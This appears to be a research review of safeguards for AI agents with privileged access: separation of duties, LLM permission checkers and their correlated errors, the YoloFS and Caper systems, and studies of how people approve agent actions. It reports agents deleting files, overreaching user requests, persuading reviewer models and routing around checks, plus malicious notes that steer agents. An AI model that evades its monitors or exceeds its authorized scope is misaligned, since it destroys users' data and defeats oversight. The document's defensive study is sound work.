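Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes software that applies separation of duties to an agent's actions on a computer. Suppose the agent wants to delete an old budget file. The request passes through four roles:

1. The planner drafts a short record that names the operation (delete) and the file's full path, and prepares the script that will carry it out.
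2. The policy gate compares the record with a file of 17 rules, then allows the deletion, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers, the gate refuses. When it approves, it stores a hash of the script, a short code computed from the script's exact contents.
3. The executor computes the hash again just before running the script. If even one character has changed, the two codes differ and the executor refuses. If they match, it marks the approval as used and deletes the file.
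4. The auditor regularly reads the log of requests, verdicts and results, and reports anything that remains unresolved.

Jing tied each approval to exact contents and a single use after tests of earlier versions showed that this was necessary. One version, which checked only the description of the action, deleted a decoy file in two of seven trials after the script had changed between approval and execution. It deleted none once Jing had added the hash check. Each approval works only once because the agent could otherwise repeat the deletion a week later, when a new file might have the same name.

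The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. But the rules cover only things a programmer can list in advance, such as protected folders, not whether the user still needs the old budget. If the rules allow deletions in the budget's folder, the user can lose the file even if all four components work perfectly.

### 313 cases on one computer

Jing tested the system on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 cases with a broken component. The main result covers 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five could never have run.

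| Protection | Disguised operations that got through | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 of 117 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that checks commands | 51 of 117 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% |

The sandbox accounts for about a quarter of the total fall, so separation of duties does not explain all of it, as Jing says. The sandbox stopped three-quarters of the operations that the four roles had let through. In a separate test with 88 usable cases, turning the sandbox off let 45 operations run that it had previously refused.

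The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing tried the relevant operations in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The rates match partly by luck, since the simulation had predicted none of those five. Three of them deleted files inside the agent's own workspace. The sandbox allows changes there, a limit that Zhong and colleagues' incident reports also showed.

The full system also blocked 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, a false denial rate of 11.1%, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate itself wrongly refused none of these tasks. Jing traces the problem to the computer's temporary folder, where the gate allowed work but the sandbox did not. Making the two agree might remove some of the denials.

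Jing, an independent researcher, designed the system, wrote the cases and judged the results, all on one Windows computer. Jing fixed the cases before testing any version and disclosed four defects in the system's own code, none of which had been found in design review. Both steps make the results easier to trust. But people who test their own defences tend to try the attacks they have already thought of, so an outsider's cases might well produce a higher figure than 7.7%.

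### Telling the model to ask first

A simpler safeguard is to instruct the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) and had each rule on 150 of the cases, five times per case. In 349 of the 447 usable answers about openly dangerous operations (78.1%), the models permitted the operation.

The 78.1% figure overstates how often the models disobeyed. When a model asked for confirmation, Jing counted the operation as permitted, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. But Jing had told the models to ask, so some of the answers counted as failures followed the instruction. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% because it never refused outright, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of its answers across all the cases. The 78.1% therefore describes an agent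 with nobody to answer its questions. With a person there to answer, the result would depend on what that person decided.

The same counting rule applies to the models and the gate, so the comparison is at least consistent. The models permitted between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised operations, compared with 7.7% for the full system, though the models were tested on a smaller sample. They also interfered less with ordinary work, with at most one of 30 tasks failing to go ahead.

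The models were also inconsistent. Jing used the setting that makes a model's answers least random, yet the models gave the same verdict all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A model that refuses an operation may therefore allow it when the agent tries again.

These results seem to conflict with Chen's, in which every model followed a rule while the rule was in its context. One likely reason is that Chen's rules named the forbidden action, such as emailing anyone outside the company, whereas Jing's models had to work out which actions were dangerous. Real users report failures even with explicit rules. In 38 of the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model did not follow an instruction, and one agent's reply described a tendency to "skip the step of checking the rules." A specific instruction is easy to add and probably prevents some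 losses, but users can't rely on it to protect anything important.

### When one agent approves another's request

Fixed rules can't determine whether a particular email matters, but a second language model might, and developers increasingly use one to check an agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses a background classifier. According to Willison (2026) in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier appears to be Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Anthropic model checks another.

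Jing quotes an industry analysis that objects to this kind of arrangement. Separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can get around this "by routing through each other." In Ji and colleagues' smart home, one agent did this by getting another to unlock the door.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which no agent can widen its own permissions and the model that reviews risky actions has no tools. The reviewer therefore can't carry out a request that another agent talks it into, but an agent can still persuade it to approve one. The agent may answer the reviewer's objections, and when the reviewer first judged a terminal command unsafe, about nine in ten second rounds ended with the command approved. The first objections may have been mostly unfounded, or the reviewer may have given way too easily.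 The test can't show which, because it used ordinary programming tasks and graded only the finished work.

Even an honest checker may make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose an inbox holds 10,000 messages that the user wants to keep. The planner would wrongly trash 2% of them, or 200. The checker, if shown all 10,000, would wrongly approve trashing 10%. If their errors are independent, the checker approves 10% of the planner's 200 mistakes, and the user loses 20 messages. If the checker makes every mistake the planner makes, the user loses all 200, as many as with no checker.

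Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one experiment, open-weight models judged the same factual claims, and the errors in two models' answers had a correlation of about 0.25. In the inbox example, that correlation would give 0.002 + 0.25 × 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.0125, or 125 lost messages. The checker would catch 75 of the planner's 200 mistakes, compared with 180 if their errors were independent. The correlation could be higher or lower for judging email, but a developer who assumes it is zero will probably overestimate how many mistakes the checker catches.

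Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when they read the activity another way. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two came from the same family.

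A more accurate checker makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may be ones the planner also makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that layers of protection that fail for the same reasons "give little more than one."

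Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving the checker a different prompt, persona or model, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. A new prompt is probably the weakest of these options, because the same model still judges the plan. Giving the checker different information is more promising. According to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, the reviewer in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output. So even if a malicious web page misleads the agent, the page's text does not reach the reviewer directly.

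Anthropic reports that this reviewer missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. A reviewer that misread the instruction in the same way would treat the deletion as authorized.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

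Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to limit the damage when nobody spots a mistake in time. YoloFS is a file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it covers terminal commands as well as the harness's own tools.

YoloFS keeps every file change an agent makes in a separate holding area. Suppose an agent runs a script to tidy the layout of some code, and the script also deletes two documents. The documents appear to be gone to the agent, but they are untouched on the disk. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices the missing documents, it can go back to the snapshot from before the script ran. The agent can't make any changes permanent itself. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either makes them permanent or discards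 them.

Holding changes back doesn't protect secrets such as passwords, because reading can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user when the agent tries to open a file in an area the user has marked for questions. The user can answer for that one occasion or set a lasting rule for the file or its folder, such as read-only access. Users can refine these rules during the task, so they don't have to predict which files it will need. The question also names the file, which is easier to judge than a long command.

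Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for damage. In one task, it noticed that a code-checking program had deleted two files and remarked that this "seems unusual for a linting tool."

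In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script that was supposed to copy a program to another folder then deleted the original source code, which the agent took to be a normal part of the job. YoloFS still held the changes, so the user could have rejected them, and Zhong and colleagues therefore count all 11 tasks as free of lasting harm. That accurately describes the disk, but it assumes that the user would notice what the agent had missed. In these three cases the damage looked most like part of the task, and a user in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

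A second test used 112 routine tasks, each with one operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 98% of them without YoloFS and 99% with it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4 questions and succeeded in 100% of the tasks. Test software answered every question with "allow", so the experiment did not show how wisely people would reply.

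In principle, such a system could have saved the 48,218 files that Claude Code reportedly deleted in September. The deletions would have stayed in the holding area, however the agent had reached the files. But the current version runs only on Linux, and that developer was using Windows. It also protects only files, so it could not have held back the commands that Summer Yue's agent sent to Gmail.

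### Showing the checker what a command did

YoloFS shows the damage to the agent that caused it. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which shows the damage to a separate model before the change becomes permanent. A command that runs instructions stored in the project can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, so a checker that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

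Caper first runs the command in a sealed container that has no network access and that Caper can restore to its earlier state. It records the effects and gives a short report to the checker, which compares the report with the user's request. If the checker approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try a safer way.

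An extended version of the YoloFS tests covered 102 dangerous tasks. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but without the hidden damage, so blocking the safe version was always a false denial.

| Protection | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | None |
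| Caper's checker without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the same model was the checker in both. Without the report, it could reduce harm only by also blocking most of the harmless tasks. When it had the report, it reduced harm further and blocked fewer harmless tasks. This supports giving the checker information that the planner lacked when it chose the action.

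The tests suit Caper because Wu and colleagues designed the dangerous tasks so that the harm came from code that the command ran. On a broader set of 682 tasks from other researchers, the rate of harm fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper. No attacker in either test knew about Caper, and each system attempted each task only once.

YoloFS did worse here than in its own trial partly because the agent often did not undo the damage. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 of the 102 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. In ordinary use the user could still reject the held changes, so lasting harm might be less common than 35.3%. Even so, agents seem to be bad at recognizing problems they have just caused.

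Developers can't apply this method directly to email, because a trial run that sends the message causes the harm it was meant to prevent, and a simulated one can't show how the recipient will use the message. The closest equivalent is to show the checker the finished email, with its attachments and the actual addresses.

### The case for recovery and where it ends

Prevention requires someone to recognise a mistake before it happens, while a good way to recover lets the user notice it later, when a file is obviously missing. Recovery also works whatever caused the loss, whether a model misread a request, a harness dropped an instruction or a person pressed the wrong key. It also interrupts the user less, because the agent does not need to ask about every change that the user could reverse.

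L3M lets an action run without review if the system can undo it or if the user has limited its reach in advance, for example to certain websites. On 37 programming tasks, an agent with a full command line had a success rate of 41.7% within three attempts. With only the tools that needed no review, its success rate was 27.0%, about two-thirds as high. Claude Code solved 59.5% of the tasks with all its permission checks turned off.

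Reviewing terminal commands instead left the success rate about the same but added roughly 85% more model calls. The reviewer judged around 90% of the commands safe, so most of the extra calls only confirmed harmless actions. Undo adds little overhead by comparison, which is a practical reason to prefer it where it works.

Reversing an action stops working once something leaves the user's control. A sent email is on someone else's server, and someone may remember a leaked secret. The user can replace a leaked password, which limits further damage, but can't make the other side forget a settlement offer it has read. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that rewinding an agent can't undo a web request it has already made. They also concede that limiting where an agent can send information doesn't make every disclosure acceptable. An agent that can write only to the user's accountant could still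 send the accountant the wrong client's records.

Several research systems sort actions by whether they can be undone. In *CoAgent* (2026), the developer of each tool must supply a way to undo its actions in advance. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, it saves a copy from which a second script can rebuild it. External emails and payments cannot be undone, so the system holds them back until other agents whose work could conflict with them have finished. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) likewise releases irreversible actions only at the end of a group of related steps, and tries to compensate for the reversible ones if the group fails. *Cordon* (2026) separates the two kinds even more sharply, because once an action has taken effect outside the system, it is only possible to examine the record or make up for the loss.

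Delaying an action is useful only if a person or program checks it before it runs. Delays also interfere with work that depends on a reply. For example, an agent arranging a meeting can't hold all its emails until the end of the job, because it has to send the first invitation to learn which dates suit people.

Money can sometimes compensate for harm that cannot be reversed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider deposit a sum and promise, for instance, that the agent will email only people on a list. If the records show that the agent broke the promise, the user gets paid. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after the researchers made the agents keep clearer records. Its false alarm rate was about 7%. A payout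 may be fair compensation for lost work, but it does not restore a patient's privacy after their medical history has been sent to their employer.

### Trash folders, version history and delayed sending

Ordinary mail and file services already have simpler forms of these protections, and most users know how to work them.

| Feature | What the user can repair | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
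| Trash folder | A deleted message or file | The service or the agent empties the trash |
| Version history | Overwritten contents and, on some services, deleted files | The service discards old versions, or the agent erases them |
| Delayed sending | A wrong recipient, text or attachment | The message goes out |

For mail, the trash protects against the most likely accident, since agents delete messages more often than they rewrite them. This protection is stronger in Gmail than in Outlook, which has no separate permission for permanent deletion. The user also has to notice the deletion in time, because a tax record that the agent threw out a year ago is probably no longer in the trash.

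Version history usually protects files better than the trash does, because an overwritten file never enters the trash. But the history has to be stored where the agent can't erase it, as the loss of the 48,218 files showed. Both features also keep things a user may want gone, such as an email with a secret in it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an office assistant should delete only in ways the user can reverse, get confirmation before it emails outsiders, and act on no more than 100 items at once. The 100-item limit would slow down a mass deletion, but an agent working in a loop could still trash 10,000 messages in 100 batches. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that a series of actions can break a rule even though each looks acceptable alone. To catch a mass deletion split into batches, the software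 would have to count deletions over a whole session or day.

Delayed sending, in its usual form, gives the least protection of the three. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for at most 30 seconds, which is long enough to catch a typing error just after pressing the button but doesn't help a user who is away while an agent answers the mail. Outlook also has a recall feature, which can remove a message from inboxes within the same organisation but not from an outsider's. A delay of several hours would give the user a realistic chance to intervene, but it would also delay urgent replies.

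A saved draft works like a message with an unlimited delay, but any Gmail permission that lets an agent write drafts also lets it send them. A developer can avoid this problem by dividing the work as Jing does. The agent puts each message in a queue, and a separate program that holds the access token sends it after the delay or once the user approves. The approval should cover the exact recipients, text and attachments and work only once. Otherwise, the agent could change the address after the user has checked it, or send the same message again to someone else.

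## Studies of people approving an agent's actions

A queue of messages awaiting approval protects the user only if the user notices when one is wrong, and in experiments people often don't. Approval prompts leave out facts that people need, and agents ask so often that people stop reading the prompts.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

An approval prompt usually names a tool or shows a command, with buttons to allow or refuse it, but it often doesn't explain what will happen to the user's files. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requested approval for a dense line of shell code and offered to stop asking for approval of the editing command it contained. Short commands can be just as obscure. "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in setup.py, so anyone who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what they are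 approving.

Clicking "always allow" can also approve far more than the action on the screen. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email with a document attached. A user who clicks "always allow" also approves every later email, to any address and with any attachment.

Sometimes the approval prompt gives the right recipient and file name but leaves out what the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to fill a file called report.csv with details of individual invoices. When the agent asks for permission to email the file, the request looks normal because it names the auditor and the file but doesn't mention those details.

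The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
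| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but it took longer to read. Spelling out the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this benefit is uncertain, as the plausible range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one unsafe request in four. At 33 seconds each, approving actions on 10,000 messages one by one would take about 92 hours.

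### Three ways to supervise an assistant

Users might have to answer fewer questions if they could write rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who do not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had requested. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

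One group had to allow or refuse every action. For another, a language model screened the actions, allowed eight automatically and passed ten to the participant. The third group began by writing four rules, on spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each rule, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Average number of questions | Average time |
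|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model screened actions | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

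Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. Among those recruited earlier, the gap between people who wrote rules and people who approved every action was similar, at 25.0 points.

The study does not show how well fully automatic operation would work. The screening model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so people made the final decision on every one.

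### Why people's own rules protected so little

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until the assistant asked. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule.

The rules were broad, which gave people a reason to prefer being asked. "Never delete" would have blocked the deletion of the timesheet, but it would also have stopped the assistant from deleting a duplicate itinerary, which the task required. This does not fully explain the choice, because nothing the user had requested required private information. A "never" rule there would not have blocked any requested task, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask me first" and only ten chose "never". Their choice was still reasonable, because they didn't know beforehand what would come up that day.

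It is harder to explain why the people who wrote rules then approved so much. Having fewer questions to answer is probably not the reason, since the group with model screening had about the same number and approved less. The people who wrote rules may have felt safer, but they did not report feeling more in control than the others.

Some of this overreach may have been welcome. All 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it. In 56 other cases, participants' rules led the assistant to ask about something they had said beforehand an assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24. This is a better sign of a problem, although they may have changed their minds for good reasons and had no real money or data at stake.

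### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought as they pile up. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

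According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These figures do not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts.

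The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. But most testers missed the danger even at the start, so reducing the number of prompts would solve only part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. In the study of 80 volunteers, people with the barest prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. Their only task was to review requests, half of which were unsafe. People may be better at spotting danger when it is common, so the 45% figure is a poor guide to how they would do when it is rare.

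Frequent prompts also lead people to switch off protection. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Sandboxes and automatic approval

A sandbox can remove most approval requests, because an agent that can't reach anything important doesn't need permission for each step. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, which the user would otherwise have had to review manually, and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

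The reviewing agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox, however, so it can't stop Codex from deleting the wrong file in the project folder. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands, and they do not present it as a guarantee of security.

Claude Code's classifier does a similar job. In October, Anthropic announced that the classifier would also become the default in most other Claude apps, so it now matters to people who never write code.

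Most published figures on these checkers come from the companies that make them. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested three of them, including Qwen Code's. The table lists both false denials and missed dangers.

| Checker | Test | Bad actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
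| Claude Code, earlier version | Anthropic's internal records | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's study with paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Claude Code | Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7%, down from 12% | Not reported |
| Codex | OpenAI's tests | 9.7% of invented cases of overreach | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
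| Codex | Yang and colleagues | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

The independent results are much worse mainly because the bad actions looked ordinary. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 bad actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

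A person with the same information could hardly have done better. The benchmark makes requests vague on purpose, so 54% to 93% is probably far above the everyday rate. But people also leave out details when they ask for help, and more powerful models did not reliably make up for what was missing. A stronger OpenAI model approved 82 of the 84 bad Codex actions, while the usual one approved 77.

When Yang and colleagues stated the limits in the requests, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same bad actions and blocked 2% to 3% of legitimate ones. When the agents received the limits at the start of a task, they proposed no bad actions in 384 runs. An agent may lose such an instruction during a long session, as Summer Yue's did, so it is safer to put a limit in the permission settings if the settings allow it.

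Anthropic found a related weakness in its own classifier. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

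### Better choices than yes or always

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which lets a user approve more than a single action without approving every use of a tool. When an agent tries to email a brochure, the user can choose which files it may attach and who may receive them. ConLeash asks for approval again only when a later action falls outside those limits.

To do this, it describes each action by four properties:

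φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩

Four values describe an action φ: lᵢ is where the data comes from, lₒ is where it goes, τ is how sensitive it is, and E is what the action does, such as reading or deleting. The possible values form a lattice, ordered from narrower to broader. An action may proceed if φ ⊑ φ′ for some φ′ the user has already approved, meaning it is no broader than φ′ in any of the four respects. If the user has allowed reading in a sales folder, the agent can read another file there without asking. It must ask before searching the whole home directory, because the source is broader, and before deleting a sales file, because the effect is different.

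In a 16-person study, participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The higher rate does not necessarily make ConLeash less safe, because each of its permissions had a limit. The system could approve 41.9% of actions without asking again, and 15 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts. The study did not measure whether participants let fewer harmful actions through with ConLeash.

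Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had already approved, while Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Auto mode is designed to detect actions that are dangerous in themselves, not to track earlier approvals. Many of the 291 actions may have been harmless, so these counts don't measure how much damage each system would prevent.

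Users could also write absolute prohibitions in plain English, and ConLeash enforced 45 of 48. One of the failures was "don't touch my photos", which was too vague for the software to turn into a rule. Someone like Nick Davidov, whose agent deleted 15 years of family photos, might well have written the same instruction.

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule for that recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so the user should have to confirm any such rule, as Yan proposes.

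### When an agent should ask

The best argument for asking the user is that only they know whether an old budget still matters or whether a colleague should see a contract. But users who are constantly asked are less likely to think about their answers. A common proposal is to ask for approval only before rare, irreversible steps. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy of letting low-risk actions run freely and stopping higher-risk ones for review. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, follows a similar principle. Even Anthropic, which is moving away from approval prompts, advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

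There is some evidence that people pay more attention to important questions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users must reject plans because they prefer another solution rather than because they are concerned about safety, but people are at least reading the plans.

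People can still wrongly approve an action when such requests are rare. Yan's simulated day had only one request to delete something permanently, and 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action agreed to it. An assistant that is tidying an inbox can avoid the question by moving messages to the trash and showing the user one list at the end. Approval is more useful for an action that the task requires and nobody can undo, such as emailing a contract to a new address. The prompt should then show the address, the attachment and where the attachment's contents came from.

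### Who should set an agent's roles

A software maker can set an agent's roles for everyone, an administrator can set them for an organisation, or users can set their own. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) shows why a single policy for everyone is inadequate. A maker might let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That would block someone who books through a small travel agency, and would be too permissive for someone who never wants to share those details.

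Yan's results suggest that users rarely write good limits from scratch. Only the agent's maker can give everyone a safe starting point, such as an email assistant that can't send or permanently delete anything until the user adds that permission. The maker also has to ensure that the settings work as labeled. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude in May and June 2026 with a tool set to "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking. They also found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw an existing session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode could open Gmail through its remote browser, for which it offered no permission settings.

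In an organisation, an administrator should set the outer limits on what an agent can do, because an employee can't consent on behalf of the colleagues and customers whose data the agent may reach. Anthropic lets administrators turn off automatic approval and block certain actions even if an employee asks for them. Within those limits, the user should be able to narrow the agent's access to the relevant folder in a few clicks, since the administrator doesn't know which folder the user's current task concerns.

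None of these studies compared agents whose roles came from different parties, so this division of work is an inference from each party's mistakes. It works only if users can tighten an administrator's limits but not loosen them. The files an agent works on should not affect those limits either. Claude Code partly follows this principle. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings files can't switch on automatic approval or turn off permission checks. If they could, a stranger who wrote the project could decide what the agent may do on the user's computer.
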